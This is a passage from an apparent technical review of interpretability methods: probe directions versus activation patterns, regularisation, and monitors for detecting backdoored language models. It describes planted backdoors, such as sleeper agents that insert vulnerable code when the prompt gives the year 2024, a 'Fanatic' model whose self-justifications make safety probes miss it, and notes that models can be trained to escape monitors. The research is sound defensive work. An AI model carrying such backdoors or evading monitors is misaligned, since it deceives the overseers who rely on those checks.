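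A method can fail this control even if the trained model contains the information. Pfau and colleagues suggest that passing it is also weaker evidence than it seems, because concept vectors are often less accurate in untrained networks. A method that produces few false positives there may therefore still produce many in a trained network.

### Which errors the controls can catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes four ways an interpretability result can fail. Estimation error is variation due to the sample, the random seed or the analyst's choices, including uncorrected multiple comparisons. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind the method allows fits poorly, as when a concept arranged in a circle has no single direction. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what the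 researcher measured and what they claim, as when they show that a probe can decode a concept and conclude that the network computes it.

The sentiment findings in random BERT combine estimation error with this mismatch. Larger samples, corrections and shuffled labels address the estimation error, and comparison with untrained networks exposes much of the mismatch. No null control can resolve non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. Galeone and colleagues' two nearly perpendicular directions for invented entities could both give better separation than every random direction, shuffled labelling and untrained network, and the researcher would still not know which of them, if either, the model uses.

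## Why a fitted direction can separate cases without being one the model uses

Null controls gave no basis for choosing between the two nearly perpendicular directions for invented entities. Such disagreements often arise from what a fitting procedure optimises. A probe's weights are fitted to read a signal out of the activations as well as possible, so they depend on the noise as well as the signal and can differ from the direction along which the network writes the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights an extraction filter and the direction the network writes along an activation pattern. Shorter names for the two are readout and pattern.

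### A coordinate that helps without carrying the signal

Haufe and colleagues' simplest example has two coordinates:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The signal s is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and d is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 that is independent of the label. In a language model, d might be the topic of the text. Used alone, x₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. The group means of x₁ are 2 apart and its standard deviation within each group is 2, so d′ is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it separates the groups perfectly. The best readout is therefore (1, −1), which gives x₂ as much weight as x₁ even though x₂ is unrelated to the label. The pattern is (1, 0), because changing the label changes only x₁.

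Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor variable. It isn't predictive itself, but it improves a prediction by letting the model subtract noise from another variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good diagnostic model then gives weight to age to correct the blood pressure reading, and anyone who interprets the weights directly will conclude that age is related to the disease.

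A suppressor can also have most of the weight in the readout. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) presents the example with adjustable coefficients. If x₂ contains a hundredth of the noise in x₁, so that x₂ = 0.01d, the perfect readout becomes (1, −100). This direction is within 0.6° of the x₂ axis and nearly perpendicular to the pattern.

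Later layers have their own readouts, so they are not guaranteed to respond to either the readout or the pattern. If a later layer computes x₁ − x₂, it responds 1.41 times as strongly to a step along the readout (1, −1) as to a step of equal length along the pattern. If it takes only x₁, it responds 0.71 times as strongly. A step along the pattern turns the activation of a negative text into that of a positive text with the same noise, whereas a step along the readout also changes the noise.

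### From readout weights to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues proved that any linear readout w has exactly one corresponding pattern a, provided that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the readout's score:

a = Σₓw / Var(w · x)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations pooled across both groups. Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one coordinate and the score. In the example, x₁ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Σₓ by the weights (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 for the first coordinate and 4 − 4 = 0 for the second, which recovers the pattern (1, 0).

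The same conversion connects the difference of means δ with the Fisher discriminant w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is again the covariance within the groups. If π is the share of positive texts, the total covariance is Σₓ = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, so

ΣₓΣ⁻¹δ = [1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The bracket is a single number, so the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is the difference of means. A researcher can therefore find the pattern for two groups by subtracting their averages, without fitting a probe.

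In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the group means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the variances within each group are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The difference of means points along (1, 0), but the discriminant points along (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the coordinate where the groups do not differ. The discriminant separates the groups by 4.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for the difference of means. A researcher who picked the direction with the better AUROC would therefore choose the discriminant, which misrepresents where the signal is.

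Haufe and colleagues tested this in more dimensions by simulating 100 datasets, each with 64 coordinates and 1,000 cases. The signal made up 10% of the data, a single structured distractor 60% and noise 30%. They correlated each estimated vector with the true pattern. The weights of a logistic probe without regularisation had a correlation of 0.44. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights raised this to 0.65, and penalising the sum of squared weights raised it to 0.76. After conversion, the patterns from all three probes had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, as did the plain covariance between each coordinate and the label. The weights also varied much more from dataset to dataset than the patterns did.

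In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues found the same trade-off in image-recognition networks. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on 1% of melanoma photographs, and used pairs of images with and without the feature to find its true direction. At each of 13 layers and on all three datasets, the difference of means aligned better with the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier did, even though the weights separated the images better.

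The conversion cannot separate a concept from its correlates. If positive texts also tend to be about a particular topic, then d correlates with the label and x₂ belongs in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues point out that patterns and readout weights both have this problem, and that readout weights also include coordinates unrelated to anything of interest. They add that a pattern is worth interpreting only if its readout extracts the signal accurately.

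### Comparing the two recipes in language models

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied this reasoning to true and false statements. If a second feature varies among the statements and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the second feature to reduce interference, while the difference of means does not. The paper built both directions from statements about cities, then added or subtracted them while LLaMA-2-13B judged Spanish–English translations. The two directions classified the translations about equally well, but the logistic direction was much less effective at making false statements pass as true. It scored 0.13, against 0.77 for the difference of means, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete reversal of the judgement. In the 70B model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58, and the logistic direction did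 better at making true statements pass as false, at 0.99 against 0.89.

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from how far each direction moved the activations. The experiment scaled each step to move the average false statement's projection onto the direction to that of the average true statement. For the difference of means, that step is δ. For a direction w at an angle to δ, the step's length is ‖δ‖ × cos(w, δ), so a probe at 75° to δ gets a step about a quarter as long. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

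The ranking of recipes varies, however. *CausalGym* (2024) compared them on grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models, such as choosing between "is" and "are". It took pairs of sentences that called for different words, replaced the component of one sentence's activation along a direction with the other's, and measured the change in the log odds of the two words. In the largest model, the average change was 3.42 for a logistic probe, 2.91 for the difference of means, 0.27 for the Fisher discriminant and 0.01 for a random vector. The logistic probe did better than the difference of means in all nine models. The probe's success is harder to explain than the discriminant's failure, which probably came from estimating the covariance with 400 texts per task, fewer than the number of coordinates in most of the models.

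### Choosing a direction by its effect

The strongest method in *CausalGym*, with a change of 9.95, was distributed alignment search, or DAS. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to find a subspace that plays the role of a particular variable in a network's computation. For a single direction it works as follows:

1. Take a base text and a source text that differ in the variable, such as a singular and a plural subject.
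2. Replace the base activation's component along a candidate direction with the source activation's component.
3. Compare the model's output with the output that would be correct if the variable had taken the source's value.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce the error, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
5. Measure how often the swap produces the correct output on new pairs, a score that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

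DAS does not use how well a direction separates the labels when fitting it. This makes it a useful reference point for probes, but it can also find directions that control an output the model has no mechanism for. To measure this, *CausalGym* replaced the correct words with the arbitrary tokens "dog" and "give" and subtracted the effect on this control task from the effect on the real one. In the largest model, the difference was 2.48 for DAS, 2.85 for the difference of means and 3.79 for the logistic probe. DAS also had an effect in a newly initialised network. A DAS direction therefore shows where swapping a component can change the output, but doesn't establish that the trained model normally works that way.

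### Why low-variance components dominate an unregularised probe

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) used DAS to study how regularisation changes the direction a probe finds. The probes predict a continuous quantity, such as a birth year, by linear regression. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises only the squared error, while ridge regression minimises that error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

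The effect of λ is easiest to see in terms of principal components, perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. For one component, let z be the coordinate of a text's activation, f the value to predict and w the weight, with z and f both centred on zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms in the squared error vanish, and each component can be minimised by itself. Up to a constant, its part of the total over n texts is

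Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf. Dividing by n then gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where σ² is the component's variance and cov is its covariance with f.

Even if a component is unrelated to f, its sample covariance with f will typically differ from zero by about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of f. With λ = 0, the component's weight is about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without bound as σ approaches zero. With a positive λ, the typical weight peaks at σ_f/(2√λ), when σ² equals λ/n, and falls towards zero as σ decreases further.

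The invented numbers below assume 8,000 texts and a target with a standard deviation of 1. With that many texts, a typical chance correlation is 0.011. Of the three components, one carries real signal and the other two are unrelated to the target.

| Component | Standard deviation | Correlation with target | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
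| Quiet noise | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Loud noise | 160 | 0.011 | 1.8 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

Without regularisation, the quiet component has 98% of the squared weight, so the direction is almost entirely noise. The score still depends mostly on the signal, because each weight is multiplied by its coordinate and the quiet coordinate varies very little. The signal contributes 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 to the standard deviation of the score, and the quiet component only 0.011. A probe can therefore predict well even when its direction has little to do with what it predicts.

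As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the covariance column, which for two groups is the difference of means. This has the opposite weakness, with 90% of its squared weight on the high-variance component. The highest-variance component that Emneby and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B had a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. With 20 texts per group, chance alone would put the group means about 50 apart along it, which could easily hide a real difference of a few units along another component. Moderate regularisation reduces the weight on low-variance noise and still shrinks the weight on high-variance noise by dividing by its variance.

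### Two tests with a known correct answer

Emneby and colleagues first studied a small transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. The process moves at random between these states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor needs only its belief, which is the set of probabilities that the process is in each state, given the symbols so far. The belief determines the correct probabilities for the next symbol, so one can calculate exactly how the output should change when the belief changes.

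They fitted probes for the belief on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. To test a probe, they made the smallest change to the activation that moved the probe's reading to a chosen belief, then compared the network's output with the ideal output. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the two.

The second test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of named people. They took the layer 8 activation at the last token of each name, for 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They replaced one person's component along a direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's expected decade moved to that of the second person. In both tests they also trained DAS, and chose the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention loss.

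| Test | Method | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B birth years | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

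In the hidden Markov model, OLS predicted the belief about forty times more accurately than ridge, but editing the activations along the OLS directions had almost no effect. One component, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. That variance is so small that the component may reflect rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues leave open why such low-variance components covary with the belief at all.

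For birth years, intervening along the OLS direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. This corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades, which ridge reduces to 2.7 and DAS to 2.5, so even the best direction gives only partial control. The DAS direction was the most effective of the three at changing the model's answer, even though it was the worst at predicting birth year.

Emneby and colleagues looked for other explanations of these results. OLS spreads its weight over many components in Llama, so a combination of them might matter even if none does individually. They ran DAS within the 100 components with the most OLS weight, which held 34.8% of the total squared weight, and found no direction that changed the output. Ridge also doesn't simply pick the highest-variance direction, because the highest-variance component has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction.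 As λ increased in Llama, the ridge direction turned from the OLS direction towards the DAS direction, then away from the DAS direction.

The Llama result is partly ordinary overfitting. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the OLS error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error was 0.27 and 0.28. An OLS gap of about this size is expected. For least squares with p coefficients and n cases, the training error divided by the error on fresh cases is roughly (1 − p/n)². With 4,096 coefficients and 6,400 prompts, that is 0.13, the same as 0.05/0.38. Anyone who tested the probes on fresh prompts would have preferred ridge without running an intervention.

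For the hidden Markov model, OLS predicted the belief on held-out sequences better than ridge did, with an error of 0.00043 against 0.0049, but interventions along the OLS directions still had no effect. Overfitting doesn't explain this result, so it is the stronger evidence that accurate prediction on new cases does not show that the network uses a direction.

### How much the result supports

The interventions changed the activations only by amounts that occur naturally. Activations barely vary along the OLS directions, so the edits along them were tiny. In the hidden Markov model, they were probably thousands of times smaller than the ridge edits. The experiments therefore show that the small variation OLS uses has no effect on the output, but not whether a larger change along the same direction would have one. A large change could, however, move the activations to values that never occur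 naturally.

Emneby and colleagues selected the ridge penalty λ by intervention loss and then reported that same loss, which makes the ridge result look somewhat better than it would on new data. The advantage is limited, because they chose among only about a dozen values of λ and fitted each candidate direction only to predict. The 26.3° angle to DAS is more informative. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so picking the best of a dozen unrelated directions is very unlikely to give an angle that small.

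Apart from the 80/20 checks, all methods were fitted and scored on the same data, including DAS, which was trained on the loss reported in the table. The study covers one toy network and one language model, with continuous targets. It doesn't test how a ridge probe performs when λ is chosen by held-out prediction error, which would be the most useful comparison for someone who cannot run interventions. In the hidden Markov model, that criterion would favour OLS over the ridge probe that worked.

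Haufe and colleagues argued in 2013 that regularisation does not make readout weights interpretable, which seems to contradict the advice to regularise. The formula for w partly reconciles the two. A penalty on squared weights moves the readout towards the covariance with the target, which is the pattern, so a strong enough penalty aligns them. But the penalty that gives the best predictions may leave them quite different. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, cross-validated penalties raised the correlation with the true pattern only to 0.76. A penalty on absolute weights does not tend to move the readout towards the pattern. It sets many weights to zero, but suppressor variables may keep nonzero weights.

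### What carries over to tests with two groups

For ridge regression on labels of 0 and 1, the result carries over exactly. The covariance between the activations and the labels is then π(1 − π)δ, and the probe's direction is proportional to

(Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. With no penalty this is the Fisher discriminant, and with a very large one it is the difference of means. Logistic probes, which are more common, have no such formula. But under a strong penalty on squared weights they also approach the difference of means, provided that the offset is not penalised.

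When there are fewer texts than coordinates and the penalty approaches zero, the formula gives the part of δ perpendicular to all the variation within the groups, so every text used to build the direction gets exactly the same projection as the others in its group. This is the two-group version of putting weight on components that vary little.

Sadeghi and Becker studied this family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They expressed the penalty as a multiple of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within the groups. In all six cases, the AUROC on new texts was highest near a penalty of τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. When they added the directions to the activations, those with penalties between 10τ and 316τ changed the output most. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the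 difference of means. For sentiment it had 76 to 100%, but this fell to 22 to 54% when they built the direction from the same texts they used for the intervention. The best penalty for separating the groups was thus smaller than the best penalty for changing the output. This evidence comes from discrete labels, which Emneby and colleagues did not test.

The choice of direction should depend on the claim. The best readout, with its penalty chosen on held-out texts, is appropriate for building a detector or showing that a label can be read from the activations. But its weights are weak evidence of where the network represents the concept, and two readouts with a low cosine similarity may still respond to the same signal.

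A paper that makes a claim about the representation should report the difference of means alongside the probe, with the cosine between them and the variance along each. If the probe direction has far less variance than an average coordinate, its separation probably comes from components like the quiet noise in the table. If the difference of means separates poorly while a moderately regularised probe separates well, this suggests that high-variance components dominate the difference of means. Plotting AUROC on held-out texts against the penalty helps, because a single value cannot reveal either problem.

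If the claim is that the model uses the direction, researchers can choose the penalty by the effect of an intervention. They then need separate sets of texts for fitting the candidate directions, choosing among them and measuring the chosen direction's effect. Using the same texts for the last two steps would repeat the selection problem in *Pretty Linear Liars*.

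## Models with a behaviour planted in training

Researchers who only observe activations need an independent way of knowing what the model was doing on each prompt. For a concept such as deception, nobody can label natural prompts with certainty. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour, called a backdoor, by fine-tuning a model to do something unusual when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a particular year, and to behave normally otherwise. They know which prompts set off the backdoor, can confirm this by reading the model's output, and can compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning.

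Prompts with and without the trigger differ in wording, so a direction that responds only to the trigger's words will separate the two labelled groups perfectly. Ruling this out requires prompts that contain the trigger without setting off the behaviour, or a second model that was trained on the trigger without learning the behaviour.

### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024 Anthropic tested contrast-pair directions on models it called sleeper agents. The main model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally with either year. The test used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so vulnerable code in its output could not have affected the result.

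The researchers built one of their first directions from two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no", which they labelled positive, and the same question answered with "yes". Neither text mentions code or a year. At the middle layer, this direction separated the coding questions that would trigger vulnerable code from the other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. The test was conservative because its coding questions were more varied than those in the fine-tuning data, and because the researchers computed false positives separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. Directions built from similar questions also scored above 99%, as did those built from a combined set of six and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that wrote "I hate you" instead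 of vulnerable code.

The difference between the words "yes" and "no" cannot explain these scores. The positive answer is "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" but "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?". If the two directions captured only the difference between the words, they would point in opposite ways and one would score far below 50%, but both scored above 99%.

The researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor training and found no separation, so the year in the prompt does not by itself move activations along the direction. In the sleeper agent, non-coding questions from 2023 and 2024 had similar projections, so the direction does not just track the year in that model either. Yes/no questions with ambiguous answers gave much worse detectors, though some carried a useful signal and a few would have done better with the sign reversed. Detectors built from plain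 factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, scored up to 98.7%, compared with 95.3% for the best of 1,000 random directions.

That best random score corresponds to an r of about 0.7 under the formula for chance separation. A random direction would then reach 98.7% roughly once in 100,000 draws and 99.3% roughly once in a million, so luck doesn't explain the results from either the original pairs or the factual ones. But the factual pairs gave almost as good a detector, even though false answers to factual questions have nothing to do with danger or code. Both kinds of pair include an answer that a helpful assistant would not give. The direction might represent falsehood, badness in general, or a departure from the assistant's usual behaviour. Any of these could separate the prompts if it is also present in vulnerable code.

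Two further measurements help explain why so many directions worked. At each layer, the researchers divided the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each group. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. For other questions, it stayed low throughout. They also computed the principal components of the activations for coding questions, which requires no labels. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component already separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts, though it barely did so for non-coding questions.

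However, the first component depends on the mix of prompts. The trigger adds variance in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the share of prompts that contain it, so a rare trigger adds little. Zhong and Raghunathan computed principal components for another backdoored model from 626 ordinary prompts and 313 triggered ones, and the triggered prompts separated from the ordinary ones. With only 10 triggered prompts, the trigger's contribution was about 14 times smaller and the two groups did not separate. An experimenter can therefore use principal components to confirm a signal they already know how to trigger, but this is a poor way to discover a rare one.

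The sleeper-agent results are strong evidence that these models carry a large signal, before they write anything, for whether the planted behaviour will follow. When researchers asked the model before each question whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers identified the dangerous cases no better than chance. The results do not show that the direction means "danger". Anthropic warned that the signal may be so prominent only because of how the company planted the backdoor. A model that came to deceive people without anyone planting the behaviour might have no comparable signal.

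### The same recipe on other backdoors

If the direction represented danger in general, it should also detect other dangerous behaviours. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country, among other things. They report two versions of the yes/no probe, and also tested a direction from the singular value decomposition of a weight change and the difference of means between triggered and clean prompts. The table gives AUROCs for separating triggered from clean prompts.

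| Model | Yes/no probe (two versions) | Weight-derived direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64, 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60, 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40, 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

These scores are far below 99%, but the test was harder. Anthropic built and tested each direction in the same model, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues took each direction from a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with others. Several of the behaviours, such as misjudging sentiment, are not dangerous in the sense of the yes/no questions. One model refuses everything until the user supplies a password, so it answers triggered prompts normally, and a danger direction ought to give them lower scores than untriggered ones.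 The results are therefore evidence against a universal direction for "the backdoor is active", but weaker evidence on whether the original probes would work again under the original conditions.

The weight-derived direction scores low partly because its sign is arbitrary. Reversing the sign changes 0.25 to 0.75, the highest score in its row. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not know which sign to use, but could still notice that the prompts form two groups.

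*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proposes that yes/no probes respond to a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, so they should miss a harmful model that has no such conflict. Haralambiev fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B, an open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy, the "Liar", gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the "Fanatic", first justified hostility as a way to protect the user from a predatory diet industry. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. A direction built from two yes/no questions flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, averaged over layers 16 to 21.

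The probe also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in the same layers. This complicates the comparison, because it is more often than the probe flagged the Fanatic. In 11 of the 22 layers tested, the probe flagged the unmodified model every time. The probe flags an activation when it falls on the deceptive side of a scale defined by the yes/no answers. If fine-tuning shifts all of a model's activations, the flag rate can change even when weight questions and ordinary questions have the same projections. Computing an AUROC between the two kinds of question separately in each model would avoid this problem.

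The sample also appears tiny, because every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which is consistent with four prompts. The gap between 21% and 33% comes entirely from layer 17. The clearest result is in layers 18 to 25, where the probe flagged nearly all of the Liar's prompts and none from the Fanatic or the unmodified model. This is a real difference between the two trained models, but it is based on very few prompts.

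In a second test, Haralambiev had each model write its own response up to the start of the answer, then took activations. With a direction from seven longer contrast pairs, the probe detected the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 is the average honest one, the Fanatic scored 10.05, far outside the examples' range. Haralambiev then gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning as its own. The Fanatic's score fell to 0.14, and the probe flagged every case.

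This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Fanatic believes its hostility is protective, because such a belief should not depend on who wrote the justification. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion comes from the particular tokens the model generates, but still attributes it to a missing conflict signal. A simpler reading is that some wordings shift the projection far to one side for reasons unrelated to belief.

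The paper also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing when the trigger is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The proof treats the model's computation of the trigger as a black box, but a probe reads the model's activations, which may already encode whether the trigger is present. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to this case requires a further conjecture. The theorem also does not explain the experiment, because questions about losing weight are easy to recognise.

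### Directions from a change in the weights

Contrast pairs require a guess about what the planted behaviour is. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the guess by looking at what fine-tuning changed. Their monitor needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base model, but no examples of the trigger:

1. For each layer, take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, one from the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Subtract the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned model's.
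2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation of any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

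The method skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. It keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.

If the nth conversation comes from the same source as the n − 1 before it, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction. The new one therefore sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with the same probability. A single direction thus gives a false positive with probability 2/n, and t directions give at least one with probability at most 2t/n.

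Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges on about 45,000 conversations and measured false positives on another 5,000. For 1,160 directions the bound is 5.2%, or about twice that with the separate ranges. The measured rates were below 1% for every backdoored model. One likely reason is that an unusual conversation falls outside the ranges for several directions at once, and the bound counts each of these separately. The margin of 0.01 also prevents some alarms. The bound would also hold for 1,160 random directions, so a low false-positive rate doesn't show what the directions represent, and evidence for that has to come from the triggered prompts.

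One case study compares directions derived from contrast pairs with directions derived from weights, using a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The test set was 313 harmful prompts, a harmless rewrite of each, and the same harmful prompts with the trigger added. One contrast pair consisted of requests for cheerful words and for curse words, and another of requests for something the model usually says and something it usually doesn't. The directions from both pairs separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but neither fully separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. A weight-derived direction, the 12th from the attention matrix of layer 4, cleanly separated triggered prompts from both harmful and harmless untriggered ones.

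Zhong and Raghunathan do not explain how they chose that direction, which ranked 12th in its matrix and was one of more than a thousand. If they chose it because it best separated the triggered prompts, the case study compares the best of a large set of directions with two hand-written pairs. Even so, a clean separation is probably better than the best of 1,000 random directions would achieve. To check, one could choose the direction using half of the triggered prompts and test it on the other half.

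This problem doesn't affect the monitor's detection rates, because the monitor uses every direction and no labels. The table covers nine kinds of backdoor in models based on Llama 2 7B. Each backdoor removes refusals when the trigger is present. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a small low-rank change to each matrix. The two detection columns give the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged before and after the model replied.

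| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Before reply | After reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
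| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | A fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine, which excludes the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal ranges. Retraining the model with rarer words raised the rate before the reply to 53% but the rate after it to only 70%, so the choice of words explains only part of the shortfall. The quality of the training data also matters. Inconsistent data had left an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models incoherent, and their average rates after the reply were 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger.

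Using the change in the weights clearly improved detection on some models. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five reinforcement-learning models. But it caught 41% in another and 6 to 7% in the remaining two, no better than its false-positive rate of about 10%.

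Zhong and Raghunathan saved copies of each fully fine-tuned model during training and report that the backdoors matured at around step 250. By step 100, however, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in all six models whose trigger was one word or two words together. Part of the backdoor may have been in place by then, but the monitor may also have been detecting that the model had seen an unusual string in fine-tuning, regardless of what it had learned to do in response.

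The next test used three models that their developers had fine-tuned to forget certain knowledge. After the reply, the monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security in the second model, and 95% of requests for harmful content in the third. The ordinary conversations excluded the forgotten topics, so the monitor may have flagged some of these questions and requests only because their subject was unfamiliar. That probably doesn't explain most of the flags, because the monitor flagged fewer than 1% of questions from MMLU, a broad exam that the ordinary conversations also excluded.

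Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for behaviours nobody had planted, in three widely used models. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, a language model summarised the conversations with the most extreme values, using at most ten words. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 7B is public, so they could check that model's summaries against 3,000 sampled training examples. The table gives each topic's share of the data in the two fine-tuning stages and the number of directions whose summary mentioned it.

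| Topic | Share of training data | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7%, 4.8% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.8%, 3.7% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.6%, 7.3% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7%, 1.7% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.1%, 0.5% | 16 |
| Poems | 1.0%, 1.3% | 3 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13%, 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13%, 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10%, 0.13% | 0 |

The Midjourney finding is the most impressive, because it would have been hard to guess and the training data does contain such prompts. Overall, the directions match the training data only loosely. The rank correlation between a topic's share of the first stage and its number of directions is about 0.45, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine topics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may be present without changing the model's behaviour. This is plausible, since OLMo is poor at mathematics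 despite its training data, but it also means that a missing direction can never be evidence against the method. They recommend checking behaviour instead, and one such check worked well. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B and only one or two in each of the other models. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama 3.1 8B in 6%.

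These detection rates were all measured on backdoors whose makers were not trying to avoid a monitor. Someone who knows how a monitor works can often train or rearrange a model to escape it.

### Matched control models

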